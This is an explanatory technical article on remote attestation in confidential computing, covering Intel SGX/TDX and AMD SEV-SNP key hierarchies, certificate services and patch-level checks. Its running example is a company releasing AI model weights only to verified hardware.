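# Chipmaker keys and attestation services as central points of trust in confidential computing

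## How attestation works and why it rests on the chipmaker

Confidential computing lets someone run a program on another party's computer without that computer's operator being able to read or alter what the program does. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or network, but a program has to decrypt the data to work on it, which leaves it unencrypted in the machine's memory. Cloud customers rent virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, and many of them share one physical server. The operator's hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, can normally read all of their memory. Newer server processors from Intel and AMD and newer graphics processors (GPUs) from NVIDIA block this access.

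The customer cannot see the server, though, and so relies on a signed message from the chip to tell whether the protection is on. The customer accepts the signature because the chipmaker has certified the chip's key.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is the part of a processor that isolates and encrypts a program or a whole virtual machine. An engine in the chip encrypts what the protected program writes to main memory and decrypts it on the way back, using a key that no other software on the machine can obtain. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes two designs. Intel's SGX protects part of a single application, which programmers have to restructure to fit. Intel's later TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine without changes to the software inside.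 In either design the operator can still turn the machine off, so a TEE cannot guarantee that a program keeps running.

Security engineers judge such designs by their trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware, microcode and other software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Firmware and microcode are the low-level code that runs the chip itself. On an ordinary cloud server, the TCB includes the hypervisor, the host operating system and, in effect, the operator's staff. A TEE reduces it to the customer's own program, the processor and the vendor's firmware for that processor. ANSSI adds that cloud providers tend to insert their own code into the customer's part of the TCB, such as the firmware that boots the virtual machine.

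Isolation alone would do little for a distant customer. As Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on AMD's design, an operator could run the customer's program unprotected and claim otherwise, or change the code before loading it. Remote attestation lets a distant party use signed evidence to check what hardware and software it is dealing with.

### Attestation, step by step

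Suppose a company has trained an AI model and wants to run it on a rented server. It has to protect the weights, the numbers that training produced, because anyone with a copy can run the model. The company encrypts the weights before uploading them and keeps the decryption key on its own key server. The operator of the rented machine can copy the encrypted file but cannot use it without the key. The company must then decide when the key server should release the key.

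Protecting a model this way is a standard use of attestation. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general description of attestation, includes it among its reference cases, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a reference design. *RFC 9334* calls the software that checks the evidence the verifier, and the party that acts on the result the relying party. Here the company's key server can be both.

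The chip begins by measuring the virtual machine as it loads. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a larger body of data in such a way that changing one byte changes the number, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same number. AMD's chips build the hash up one page of memory at a time:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page's contents, page address, page type, permissions)

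The hash function here is SHA-384. The final digest therefore depends on every byte of the ordinary pages, where each page went and the order of loading. It does not cover the weights or any code that the virtual machine fetches after it starts. The operator can read the starting image, so in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design the company puts no secrets in it. The image is a general-purpose loader whose source code all parties can inspect.

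Next the chip produces and signs an attestation report, which Intel calls a quote. A digital signature is a value computed from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The chip derives its private signing key from a device root secret in its fuses, which are on-chip storage that the factory writes by a permanent physical change. The derivation uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. A chip's signing key that the manufacturer has certified is called an endorsement key.

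On AMD's chips the report is about a kilobyte long and contains the measurement, the firmware versions, an identifier for the chip, and a flag for whether debugging is on. It also has 64 bytes that the virtual machine fills in to tie the report to this exchange. The virtual machine generates a fresh key pair, hashes the public key together with a random number that the verifier has just sent, and puts the hash in the report. The random number lets the verifier check that the report is not a replay of an old one, and the key server can encrypt its reply with the public key so that only this virtual machine can read it.

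The verifier now has a signature from a chip it has no record of, so it checks the certificate chain. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. In AMD's hierarchy, an intermediate key signs the certificate for the chip's key, and AMD's root key signs the certificate for the intermediate key. Each processor family has its own intermediate key. No higher key certifies the root key, so the verifier must already hold a copy of the root's public key and accept it without further proof, which makes that key a trust anchor. Asad and colleagues advise building the copy into the verifier, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false root if the verifier downloaded it each time.

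AMD keeps its private root key in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign internally without releasing the key, and uses it only to sign intermediate certificates. The verifier also checks the vendor's certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list of certificates that should no longer be trusted. Some vendors instead answer queries about individual certificates through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

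A valid certificate chain shows only that a genuine chip signed the report, so the verifier must also compare the report's contents with the values it expects. For the firmware, it uses reference values, which are the measurements or versions that the vendor publishes as genuine. For its own virtual machine, the company calculates the expected digest in advance. This requires a build process that produces byte-for-byte identical output every time, because even a timestamp left in a file can change the digest. The verifier also rejects a report if debugging is on, the firmware is too old, or the random number is wrong.

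If every check passes, the key server encrypts the decryption key under the fresh public key and sends it back. The operator's software relays the message but cannot decrypt it. The virtual machine recovers the key and decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

The weights in the example also have to reach a GPU. NVIDIA's GPUs have their own signing keys and reports, so the key server may have to check chains to two vendors' roots. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup. If someone breaks into the virtual machine an hour later through a software flaw, the earlier report is still valid.

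NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a service that keeps the model encrypted until attestation passes. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published a developer preview of an open standard for releasing weights this way, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers. The public test suite is a weaker check because it uses synthetic certificate roots and skips the GPU cryptography.

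### What the chipmaker controls

A chipmaker's certificate keys determine which chips count as genuine in attestation, and its separate firmware signing key determines which firmware does. A chip will not run firmware or microcode without a valid signature from the chipmaker.

Someone who misused the certificate keys could get verifiers to accept a signing key that isn't in any chip. An attacker misusing the firmware signing key would need a real chip, but could load altered firmware onto it. On AMD processors the firmware computes the measurement and issues the report, so the chip could then pass every signature check while reporting code it never loaded.

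Honest firmware has bugs too, and a vendor's signature on a flawed version does not stop being mathematically valid when a better version comes out. Vendors therefore attach a security version number (SVN) to each component and raise it when they fix a security flaw, and verifiers set a minimum. Old firmware must also be unable to pass itself off as new. Shen and Qin's *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how AMD arranges this. Reduced to one component, with *s* for the chip's secret, *H* for a one-way hash and *N* for the highest possible version, firmware of version *v* works from

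k(v) = H applied N − v times to s

Firmware version 4 can hash its value once to get version 3's value, but version 3 would have to reverse the hash to get version 4's. Since AMD certifies a different key for each version, a machine running old firmware should not be able to sign a report that verifies against the newer version's certificate.

Chipmakers also run the online services that verifiers depend on. An IETF wiki page documents AMD's Key Distribution Service, a public web server. If a verifier supplies a processor family's name, the server returns the root and intermediate certificates and the revocation list. If the verifier also supplies a chip's identifier and firmware versions, the server returns that chip's certificate, whose version numbers serve as reference values.

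A server of this sort only distributes files that the vendor has already signed. An intruder on the server could withhold a certificate or keep serving an old revocation list, but could not forge a certificate without the signing key. Other services verify the reports themselves. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service compares the GPU's report, together with the processor's measurements, against reference values. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a commercial model-hosting product that leaves verification to Intel Trust Authority, which Intel runs. A customer who relies on such a service has to trust its code and whatever key authenticates its answers, as well as the chipmakers' keys. These services are convenient because, as *TrustMee* (2026) points out, attestation remains vendor-specific, and a company that checks reports itself has to handle each vendor's format.

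### One vendor in place of many parties

Asad and colleagues write that AMD's approach "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". The customer no longer has to trust the operator's hypervisor, host operating system, management software or administrators, but still has to trust the vendor's manufacturing, key management and firmware, as well as the cryptography.

The customer must still trust the cloud operator to some extent, because the operator has physical possession of the machine and the hardware vendors do not promise protection against invasive physical attacks. As Asad and colleagues note, the customer trusts the cloud company as the keeper of the hardware while distrusting it as the operator of the hypervisor.

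They consider this a good bargain because a failure at AMD would be a single well-defined event, whereas any of many parties might misbehave in an ordinary cloud. They write for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, but their argument is sound for an individual customer. It is weaker for customers as a whole, because a corrupt administrator can harm the clients of one cloud, while a failure of a chipmaker's certificate keys affects every verifier that accepts that chipmaker's root, whichever cloud the machines are in. Such a failure may also go unnoticed, since a verifier cannot distinguish a forged report with a valid certificate chain from a real one.

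Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that nothing in the protocol would stop a manufacturer and a spy agency, acting together, from issuing valid attestations for a process of their choosing. They add that this would not necessarily let the conspirators decrypt a TEE that is already running, but it would let them add a fake one to a network. A fake TEE that passed attestation would be enough to obtain a company's model weights, because the company's key server gives the key to any machine that passes.

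According to ANSSI, confidential computing offers no protection against manufacturers, their suppliers or anyone powerful enough to coerce them. ANSSI also considers it too weak against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, but still recommends it as an extra layer of defence.

### Why accepting any genuine chip is risky

The simplest rule for a verifier is to accept every chip that the vendor has certified. *RFC 9334* warns against using such a rule as the only test of authorisation. For example, an enterprise may want to admit the laptops it owns, but not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The attestation report does not help the verifier make this distinction. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that reports from Intel's and AMD's virtual-machine TEEs show that a chip is genuine but not where it is, so a server on a workbench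 passes as easily as one in a guarded data centre.

So an attacker who wants the weights doesn't need to attack the company's rented server. They can extract the signing key from any chip the verifier would accept, including one they bought for the purpose. *Attestable Audit* (2026) puts the cost of the equipment at under a thousand dollars on current platforms. The attacker then writes a report with the measurement the company expects, inserts their own public key and signs it. If they can reach the key server, it validates the chain and encrypts the weights' decryption key with the attacker's public key, even though no protected machine was involved. A verifier cannot tell from a valid signature whether the chip or a thief made it, a limit that Help Net Security also notes for OPAQUE's standard. The company's protection is therefore only as good as that of the weakest chip the verifier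 accepts, and the verifier may accept every unrevoked processor in a product family. Revocation helps only after someone has noticed the theft.

A company can limit the chips it trusts to those that it or its cloud provider owns. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the owner sign a certificate over each chip's identifier, which the verifier checks alongside the vendor's certificate chain. A key stolen from another chip then fails, because the vendor's certificate ties it to an identifier the owner has not signed. However, this defence relies on the vendor's certificates being truthful, and anyone who held the vendor's certificate keys could issue one with any identifier.

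## Intel: the keys and services behind SGX and TDX attestation

An AMD chip signs its attestation reports with the key that AMD has certified. On Intel's processors, the key that Intel certifies signs a statement about a second key on the same machine, and that second key signs the quotes. Intel built this system for SGX, whose protected regions of memory are called enclaves. It later reused the system for TDX, so a quote about a whole virtual machine also passes through SGX enclaves.

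### From the fuses to the quote

Each SGX processor has two device root secrets in its fuses. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) calls them the Provisioning Root Key and the Sealing Root Key. According to the paper, written entirely by Intel engineers, the company stores a copy of the provisioning key. Intel has said that it does not keep the sealing key.

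No program can read either secret. An enclave can only run a processor instruction that returns a key computed from one of them. Swami (2017), in *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient*, gives the computation, which in simplified form is

derived key = KDF(root secret, key name, enclave's measurement, enclave's signer, enclave's attributes, random value)

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way function that derives many secrets from one. The signer is a hash of the public key that verifies the enclave's signature. An enclave can have the processor leave some of these fields at zero, but it cannot supply another enclave's values, because the processor fills them in from its own record of what is running. One enclave therefore cannot obtain another's keys.

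Enclaves use keys derived from the sealing secret to encrypt data for storage and to check other enclaves on the same chip. Attestation to outsiders depends on the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which is derived from the provisioning secret. The private half of the PCK exists only inside the Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE), a small enclave that Intel writes and signs. The PCK is specific to the chip, the security versions of its hardware and firmware, and the version of the PCE, so a machine that installs a security update gets a new PCK and needs a new certificate.

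Only Intel can supply a working PCE because, according to the documentation for its caching service, only enclaves signed by Intel can access the PCK. The signer field in the formula above enforces this restriction, because an enclave signed by another company would derive a different key, for which Intel has issued no certificate. On early SGX chips, an Intel program called the Launch Enclave also had to approve any enclave before it could start, and Swami found that it denied provisioning-key access to any enclave that Intel had not signed. Some newer chips let the machine's owner install a different launch enclave.

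A separate Intel program, the Quoting Enclave, produces the quotes, following steps described in the manual for Intel's quote library (Intel, 2025). It generates a new key pair, the attestation key, for the standard signature algorithm ECDSA. It then has the processor issue a local report, which briefly describes the enclave and includes a hash of the new public key. The report carries an authentication code that only another enclave on the same chip can check. The PCE checks the code and signs the report with the PCK.

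The Quoting Enclave can then do for other software what the PCE did for it. An application's enclave gives the Quoting Enclave a local report, which a distant party could not check because the secret key needed to do so never leaves the chip. The Quoting Enclave checks the report and signs it with the attestation key, producing a quote that anyone can verify. In principle, a data centre could write its own Quoting Enclave, since Intel's documentation says only that the enclave is "generally" signed by Intel.

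*Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes how Intel extended SGX's attestation system to TDX. TDX has its own Quoting Enclave, which signs reports about protected virtual machines (Intel calls them trust domains). This is also an SGX enclave, and the same PCE certifies its attestation key, so every TDX quote depends on SGX working correctly on the same machine. Someone who extracted the PCK from one chip could certify their own attestation key and forge quotes for SGX or TDX, even if TDX itself had no flaw. A flawed PCE signed by Intel would expose both in the same way.

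### From the chip to Intel's root

Intel can certify a PCK without receiving anything from the chip, because it can compute the same key from its copy of the provisioning secret. A server with several processor sockets generates a shared secret when it is first set up, so its owner has to register the server with Intel before Intel can issue the certificate.

Intel's (2020) specification covers five kinds of certificate and three revocation lists. The table also includes the attestation key, which has no Intel certificate.

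| Key | Where the private half is | What it signs | Lifetime of its certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX root | Intel | Certificates for the intermediates and the TCB signing key; the root's revocation list | To the end of 2049 |
| Platform and Processor intermediates | Intel | PCK certificates and the lists that revoke them | About 15 years |
| TCB signing key | Intel | TCB information and enclave identities | About 7 years |
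| PCK | The chip's PCE | The Quoting Enclave's local report | About 7 years |
| Attestation key | The machine's Quoting Enclave | Quotes | None |

The Platform intermediate serves multi-socket machines and the Processor intermediate serves single-socket ones. Neither can create further intermediates. Besides a public key, a PCK certificate lists an identifier for the platform, a code for the processor model, the PCE's version, and the security version numbers (SVNs) of 16 components of the TCB. It therefore certifies a chip at a particular patch level, and Intel issues a separate certificate for each level it recognises.

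SGX and TDX both use the SGX root as their trust anchor, and Intel's verification library has that root's public key built in. *EnclaveX* (2026), which presents a system for running AI models on protected processors and GPUs together, reports that the library could not verify quotes from a pre-production Intel machine because they lead up to a different root key.

### Checking a TDX quote

In the earlier example, the company's key server must check the quote from the rented virtual machine before it releases the decryption key for the model weights. To do this, the server needs four kinds of signed item, all from Intel's Provisioning Certification Service (PCS): the PCK certificate, the certificate revocation lists (CRLs), the TCB information for that processor model, and the identity of the Quoting Enclave.

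The server first verifies the PCK certificate up to the root and checks that neither the PCK certificate nor the intermediate certificate is on a revocation list. It then uses the PCK's public key to verify the signature on the Quoting Enclave's local report, and confirms that the hash in that report matches the attestation key. It uses the attestation key to verify the signature on the quote.

The PCE's signature ties the attestation key to an enclave on a genuine chip, but these signatures do not show that it is the right enclave. A different enclave might sign quotes for code that never ran. The server therefore compares the local report with the enclave identity that Intel publishes, which gives the expected signer, product number and attributes, and a status for each listed version.

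Next comes the patch level, for which Intel prescribes a procedure in the documentation of the PCS. The TCB information is a table with the newest level first. Each row gives minimum SVNs: sixteen for the processor's components (C₁ to C₁₆), one for the PCE (P), and sixteen for TDX's own components (T₀ to T₁₅). The server takes the corresponding numbers c and p from the PCK certificate and t from the quote. A row matches if

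cᵢ ≥ Cᵢ for every i, p ≥ P, and tⱼ ≥ Tⱼ for every j

The server stops at the first row that matches and reads the status there. If no row matches, Intel does not support the platform. In Intel's sample table, the two rows have the same requirements except for the PCE's version. The row dated November 2021 requires at least version 11 and has the status "UpToDate", while the row dated January 2018 requires at least version 5 and is marked "OutOfDate". A machine with version 9 fails the newer row and matches the older one, so it counts as out of date even if everything else on it is current. For later versions of the TDX module, the Intel-signed software that manages the protected virtual machines, the server looks up the module's version separately.

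Some statuses fall between the two. "SWHardeningNeeded", for example, means the platform is up to date but the software inside the enclave may need changes to withstand a known problem. Intel leaves the decision to the relying party, which may accept an out-of-date machine if the missing fixes are minor. The key server must still compare the virtual machine's measurement and the random number with the values it expects, as on any vendor's hardware.

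Intel's library can run these checks as an ordinary program on any machine or inside an Intel-signed verification enclave. The enclave lets another party confirm that the genuine verification code produced the result.

### What Intel controls through the Provisioning Certification Service

Intel can exclude a machine from attestation by revoking its Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) certificate or by not issuing one. Its Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) already returns an error for patch levels below the minimum it supports.

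TCB information affects more machines, because one table covers every processor of a model. By editing a row, Intel can change the status of all machines at that level from acceptable to unacceptable, or back, without changing the machines themselves. The table also identifies the signer that verifiers should expect for the TDX module. A changed enclave identity could make every verifier that downloads it accept a different Quoting Enclave.

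A single TCB signing key signs both the tables and the enclave identities, for both SGX and TDX. Someone who stole this key could not create a PCK certificate, but could publish a table that lists a machine with known vulnerabilities as fully patched. The key's certificate expired on 21 May 2025. Shortly before then, Kimura of Datachain asked on Intel's forum whether a replacement was coming, because Datachain's verifier strictly enforces the validity period of everything it downloads. An Intel moderator replied that Intel had issued one that day.

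Intel also decides when a newly found flaw affects attestation results. Requests to the PCS for TCB information have an "update" setting, which defaults to "standard". With "standard", the tables commonly take account of a flaw 12 months after its public disclosure, while with "early" they commonly do so on the day of disclosure. Intel describes the difference as a grace period, and cloud operators do need time to patch and restart large numbers of servers. But a key server that uses the default may accept an unpatched machine as up to date for about a year after the flaw becomes public. For a company guarding something as valuable as model weights, "early" is the better choice, though the company will then turn away servers whose operators are slow to patch. Intel has since added a third option, which lets a verifier request a specific numbered edition of the tables.

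A verifier does not have to contact Intel for each quote. Intel supplies the software for a local cache, the Provisioning Certificate Caching Service, which a cloud operator runs for its own data centre. Johnson and colleagues explain that the operator typically downloads the PCK certificates in bulk, and its servers can then attest without connecting to Intel. *EnclaveX* filled such a cache in advance to keep network delays out of its measurements.

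The files are signed, so whoever runs the cache cannot alter them but can withhold them or hand out old ones. In Intel's samples, the next update is due 30 days after issue, so a verifier that enforces those dates could be using a table about a month old, and one that ignores them could be using a much older one. A relying party can avoid this problem by downloading the files directly from Intel.

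Doing so makes it dependent on Intel's interface. The PCS limits the rate of requests, and anonymous users share one allowance. In *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*, Scott_R_Intel announced that Intel would shut down those two versions on 30 April 2026, six months later than first planned. That leaves version 4 for anyone building a verifier now.

### EPID, the scheme Intel retired

In SGX's first years, Intel checked the quotes itself. Processors signed them using a group signature scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). Each processor in a large group held its own private key, and a single public key verified signatures from the whole group. A signature showed that a genuine chip in the group had signed the quote, but not which one. This suited personal computers, whose owners might not want every online service to recognise their processor.

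Relying parties sent each quote to the Intel SGX Attestation Service, a free web service run by Intel, which returned the result. According to Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation*, from December 2018, the company had seen that few services let developers use the TPM, a separate security chip in many computers, for general-purpose attestation, and it did not want SGX to lack such a service.

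Intel designed the protocol by which a chip joined its EPID group so that Intel would never learn the chip's private key. Swami doubted that this worked, because during the procedure the chip uploaded a backup of the private key to Intel, encrypted under a key derived from both fuse secrets. Intel had one of those secrets, and outsiders could not tell whether the factory had generated the other inside the chip or put it in from outside. Swami advised assuming that Intel knew every chip's EPID key.

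Data-centre customers had different objections. Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation* mentions organisations that did not want to outsource trust decisions, and peer-to-peer networks that did not want a single point of verification. EPID's anonymity was also an obstacle for some customers. Intel responded with Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), the ECDSA system described above, which lets customers verify quotes on their own servers. Intel left EPID out of its Xeon Scalable server processors from the third generation onward, and wrote that customers preferred the newer method because it gave them more control and relied less on Intel's infrastructure. On 2 April 2025 Intel discontinued the EPID service, noting that many of the products that used it were no longer supported. Intel now supports only ECDSA attestation for SGX.

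The change removed Intel's server from individual attestation decisions, so an outage at Intel no longer stops attestation at once, and Intel can no longer give a false answer about one particular quote. Intel still issues the certificates and tables that every decision depends on. Machines also lost their anonymity, because the PCK certificate contains a permanent platform identifier. This is often an advantage in a data centre, since the owner's certificate that Sakurai proposes needs such an identifier.

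### Intel Trust Authority

Intel still offers to check quotes for the many customers who would rather not build a verifier. When it closed the EPID service, it recommended that users move to either DCAP or Intel Trust Authority, a hosted service then sold as Intel Tiber Trust Authority. A client program in the protected virtual machine sends the machine's quote to the service, which checks it and returns a signed token describing the results. The relying party verifies Intel's signature on the token and applies its own policy to the contents, without handling the quote.

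This brings back, as an option, the arrangement that Intel's data-centre customers had wanted to leave. Someone who stole the token-signing key could get a machine without a genuine chip approved by any relying party that relies on the tokens alone.

Clients can also use Intel Trust Authority to check GPUs. Intel (2026) describes a procedure in which the client collects evidence from a TDX virtual machine and up to eight NVIDIA GPUs. Intel Trust Authority verifies the TDX quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service, verifies the token NVIDIA returns, and includes NVIDIA's findings in its own token. Intel recommends this over checking the GPU alone because the protected virtual machine establishes trust in the GPU and controls the data sent to it.

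The combined Intel and NVIDIA check fails if either company's service fails. Intel Trust Authority issues no token when NVIDIA's service is down, and the request's random number can expire during a long delay. Customers who do not supply an NVIDIA access key get no guarantee of availability. Intel can avoid calling NVIDIA's attestation service by running NVIDIA's verification software locally, but the software still fetches reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

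## AMD: endorsement keys and the Key Distribution Service

AMD's chips sign attestation reports directly with the key that AMD certifies, so a verifier has no equivalent of Intel's Quoting Enclave to check. The AMD Secure Processor, a small computer on the same chip as the main cores, signs the reports. It runs its own firmware and starts before the main cores do. Its signing key is the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). The intermediate AMD SEV Key (ASK) certifies the VCEK, and the AMD Root Key (ARK) certifies the ASK.

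### One root for each product line

AMD has a separate root for each product line, while Intel has a single root for SGX and TDX on all its processors. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) covers Milan, Genoa and Turin, the code names for the third, fourth and fifth generations of AMD's EPYC server processors. It also covers Siena, which uses Genoa's root and intermediate keys. A verifier that accepts all of these processors needs three roots as trust anchors, and a company that wants to accept only the newest processors can leave out the older roots.

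The ARK and ASK are 4096-bit RSA keys whose certificates last 25 years. The VCEK is an ECDSA key on the P-384 curve, and its certificate lasts seven years. The ASK's certificate allows the key to sign only other certificates, so the ARK signs the revocation list.

On some processors, AMD also signed the Secure Processor's firmware with the ARK, according to *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), a study of the first three EPYC generations. The security of both the certificates and the firmware on those chips therefore depended on one private key. For its newest generation, EPYC 9006, AMD lists an improved root of trust that includes Caliptra, an open-source design for the hardware that a chip's security starts from.

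### Why AMD replaced the fixed key

The first two EPYC generations had earlier forms of AMD's protection, called SEV and SEV-ES. Each chip had a Chip Endorsement Key (CEK) that never changed. According to *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, the chip hashes a 32-byte device root secret, feeds the result and a fixed text label into a key derivation function, and converts the 56-byte output into a private key. The derivation doesn't use the firmware version number, so every firmware release gets the same key.

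The firmware version appeared only as a field in the report. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin explain how an attacker could go back to an old firmware release with a known flaw, use the flaw to read the CEK, and sign reports that claimed any version. Updating the firmware did not help, because the chip still had the stolen key and AMD could not replace it.

Shen and Qin found that Milan, AMD's first chip generation with SEV-SNP, lets an operator reinstall an old version of the bootloader at any time. The bootloader is the first firmware that the Secure Processor loads from outside the chip. The VCEK still protects customers, because old firmware gets a different signing key, whose certificate states the old version.

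### The hash chain

The derivation starts from a root seed, which the boot ROM computes from the fuses. The boot ROM is the first program the Secure Processor runs, and nobody can change it after manufacture. For one firmware component with SVN *v*, the chip follows the one-way chain described earlier, with 255 as the highest possible version:

seed(v) = SHA-384 applied 255 − v times to the root seed

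Firmware with SVN 20 uses seed(20), the root seed hashed 235 times, and firmware with SVN 3 uses seed(3), the root seed hashed 252 times. Hashing seed(20) another 17 times gives seed(3), but the hash can't be reversed to get seed(20) from seed(3).

The TCB has several components, and the chip runs one chain for each. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) lists four on Milan and Genoa:

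- the Secure Processor's bootloader
- its operating system, which AMD labels TEE
- the SNP firmware, which produces the attestation reports
- the microcode of the main cores

Turin has a fifth, labelled FMC, which AMD lists ahead of the bootloader. When the chip has finished one component's chain, it computes the starting value for the next one:

next starting value = SHA-384(eight zero bytes, then seed(v))

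Without the zero bytes, the next starting value would be SHA-384(seed(v)), which equals seed(v − 1). The two chains would then overlap, and firmware further along could obtain a seed from the previous chain. Shen and Qin count only three versioned layers on Milan, where the bootloader and the operating system are in practice one program. In the firmware that *One Glitch to Rule Them All* examined, the TEE number was fixed at zero, which fits their count.

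Each program receives only what it needs. The boot ROM computes the chain for the bootloader, erases the seeds above the bootloader's version and blocks reading of the secret fuses until the next power cycle. It then passes the bootloader the starting value for the next component and the bootloader seed one version below the current one. A bootloader with SVN 20 therefore has seed(19), and can reach seed(3) in 16 more hashes. The boot ROM takes the SVN from the firmware file's header, which AMD's signature covers, so an operator cannot relabel old firmware as new.

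Because the chains run in order, a newer version's secret yields the older ones only within a single component. An attacker who takes control of a chip through a flaw in bootloader version 3 has the starting value for everything that loads afterwards, and so can compute a key for bootloader 3 combined with SNP firmware 255, a version that may never exist. They cannot compute any key for bootloader 4. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* does not count this as a weakness, because the bootloader has more privilege than the programs it loads, and an insecure one already undermines them. A verifier still has to set a separate minimum version for each component, because if it checks only the SNP firmware version, it will accept a forgery from a chip with a broken bootloader.

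The chain depends on the firmware's version number but not on its code, so someone who gets a chip to run their own code under a high version number also gets the seeds for that number. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* proposes hashing the firmware itself into the seed, as in DICE, a device-identity standard from the Trusted Computing Group. Seeds extracted by altered firmware would then be useless, because they would depend on the alteration. However, every update, even one with no security changes, would change the signing key, and a chip could no longer compute its older keys. Shen and Qin add that AMD could not ship several firmware releases under one SVN.

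### Seeds and finished signing keys

Asad and colleagues write that an attacker who has the VCEK for one TCB version cannot work out the VCEK for another. AMD writes that the VCEK can be computed for any version up to the one now running, but firmware does this from the seeds, not from another version's VCEK.

After the microcode's chain, the chip applies SHA-384 once more to get a final seed. It puts this seed and a text label through the same key derivation function as for the CEK, which yields 56 bytes, and converts these into the ECDSA private key. The seeds can produce other keys, but nobody can work back from the private key to the final seed, because these steps are one-way.

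The reports a thief can forge therefore depend on which of these secrets they have. With a finished VCEK, they can sign reports for one chip at one exact combination of versions, and the key becomes useless once verifiers demand a newer version of any component. With the seeds from running firmware, they can also sign for that chip's older versions and for the mixed combinations described above. With the root seed, they can sign for every version, including future firmware. Researchers have extracted root seeds from Milan processors. Ordinary firmware computes older VCEKs from its seeds, so Asad and colleagues go too far when they write that any VCEK can be computed only from the fused secrets.

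AMD leaves this ability in the firmware so that customers do not lose data when the firmware is updated. A virtual machine can ask the Secure Processor for a secret key derived from the VCEK and use it to encrypt files that only the same virtual machine on the same chip should be able to read. An update changes the VCEK and therefore the secret key. The virtual machine can then request the key for the older version, decrypt its files and re-encrypt them with the new key. The firmware rejects requests for versions newer than the machine has committed to, a limit explained below.

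### Requesting a certificate

Suppose the company's key server has received an attestation report from a rented Milan machine and needs the matching certificate. It asks AMD's Key Distribution Service (KDS), whose name AMD's own documents also give as Key Distribution System and Key Derivation Service. The key server needs no account for this. Everything the KDS has to know is in the address of the request:

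- the product name, here "Milan"
- the chip identifier from the report, written as 128 hexadecimal characters
- one number for each TCB component, again from the report

AMD names the four numbers blSPL, teeSPL, snpSPL and ucodeSPL. SPL stands for security patch level, AMD's other term for an SVN. A request for a Turin chip also includes fmcSPL. If the key server leaves a number out, the KDS uses zero and returns a valid certificate for the wrong key.

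*One Glitch to Rule Them All* found that a Milan chip treats its CEK secret as a private key on a second elliptic curve and uses the corresponding 64-byte public key as its chip identifier. Turin's identifier is instead a random 8-byte serial number.

The KDS replies with a certificate that contains the VCEK's public key, the chip identifier and the version numbers. The key server verifies the ASK's signature on the certificate, compares the identifier and version numbers with those in the report, and uses the public key to verify the report.

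AMD's servers create each VCEK certificate on request, give it the serial number zero, and do not store it. The chip takes no part in the exchange, so AMD must be able to work out the chip's public key from something it holds. Signing on request also requires the ASK to be available at all times to a service that answers requests from the public internet, whereas AMD needs the ARK only occasionally and can keep it offline. AMD describes the KDS as a system of hardware security modules with supporting hardware and software, so an intruder on the web server would probably not get a copy of the ASK.

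The KDS may refuse clients that send too many requests, typically when they repeat an identical request within ten seconds. Cloud providers and verifiers can store the certificates instead. AMD writes that the service accepts version numbers higher than any firmware yet released, up to 255 for microcode and 127 for everything else, so they can also collect certificates in advance. A provider can then install a security update the day it comes out. However, the same document lists an error for any number above a component's latest, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. If the KDS does issue certificates early, a certificate for a given version is not evidence that AMD has released that version.

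A certificate also does not show whether a version is safe. The KDS interface has no counterpart to Intel's signed tables of patch levels, so the customer has to choose a minimum version for each component, for instance from AMD's security bulletins, and raise it when AMD fixes a flaw. AMD therefore has less influence over individual decisions than Intel does, but the customer has more work to do.

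### Four TCB versions in one report

An attestation report contains four TCB versions, each of them a full set of component numbers. They differ because operators can replace the SNP firmware while virtual machines are running. In AMD's terms:

- The current TCB is what the machine is running now.
- The committed TCB is the level below which the firmware will not let the operator go back in a live update.
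- The reported TCB is the version from which the chip derived the key that signed this report.
- The launch TCB is the version that was current when the virtual machine started, or when it moved to this machine.

An operator can install new firmware provisionally and test it before committing to it or returning to the old release. While the firmware is provisional, the chip signs with a key for a TCB version no newer than the committed one. The table shows the SNP firmware's security version number (SVN) as a machine moves from SVN 19 to SVN 20 while a customer's virtual machine is running.

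| Step | Current | Committed | Reported | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine starts | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| The operator installs SVN 20 provisionally | 20 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| The operator commits | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| The operator sets the reported TCB back | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |

The last step is legitimate, because AMD lets the hypervisor choose the reported TCB so that customers have time to fetch the new certificates before reports start to need them. Asad and colleagues instead say the delay gives AMD's service time to make new certificates available. AMD's explanation fits better with a service that issues certificates on demand.

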